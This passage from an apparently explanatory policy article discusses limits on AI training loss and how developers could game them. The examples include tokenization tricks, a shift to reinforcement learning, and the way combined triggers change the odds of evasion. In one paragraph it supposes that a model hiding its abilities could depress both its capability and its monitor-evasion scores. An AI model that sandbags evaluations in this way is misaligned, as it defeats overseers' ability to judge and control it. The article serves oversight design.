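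Labs can also get different figures unintentionally. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks better and closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

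The third objection is about labs that obey the rule. If a limit covers only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that, according to Anthropic, flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues worry that labs could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit.

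### Are several measures harder to game?

Kaplan proposes tracking the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, alongside loss. Whether adding measures makes a rule harder to game depends on how the rule combines them.

Suppose a dangerous model would set off three triggers, and its developer has a 30% chance of secretly getting any one reading below its threshold, independently of the others. The developer has a 2.7% chance of getting past a rule that acts on any trigger, because all three readings have to be lowered. The chance is 21.6% if the rule requires two triggers. If it requires all three, lowering one reading is enough, and the chance is 65.7%, more than twice as high as with a single measure. An average is also easy to game, because a developer can work on whichever reading takes the least effort to change. Model B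 would get under the average's threshold of 0.45 if one of its three readings fell from 0.5 to 0.34.

Kaplan's figures show the same difference. A limit that applied when loss was below 0.88 or the capability index was at least 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. A limit that required both conditions would have covered none of the four models.

The 2.7% figure holds only if each measure needs a separate trick. A model that hides its abilities could lower both its capability score and its score for evading monitors, which would bring the figure closer to 30%. The speed-up of AI research is harder for a model to fake in a test, but the company keeps the records used to calculate it. A fourth measure therefore helps most if different people control it.

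Auditing may matter more than the number of measures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to slow AI by limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. They concede that their basic accounting method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs.

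Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on perplexity, even on its own, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect the worst cheating to come to light and think the standard could then be improved. They worry mainly that a partial rule might crowd out better ones, but they judge that risk smaller than the benefit of having any working standard.

Kaplan says that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. In a layered rule, a very low loss could therefore trigger a demand for stronger oversight, since it would be good evidence that the model is capable. A high loss should never clear a model, because later training may have made it more capable than its loss indicates.
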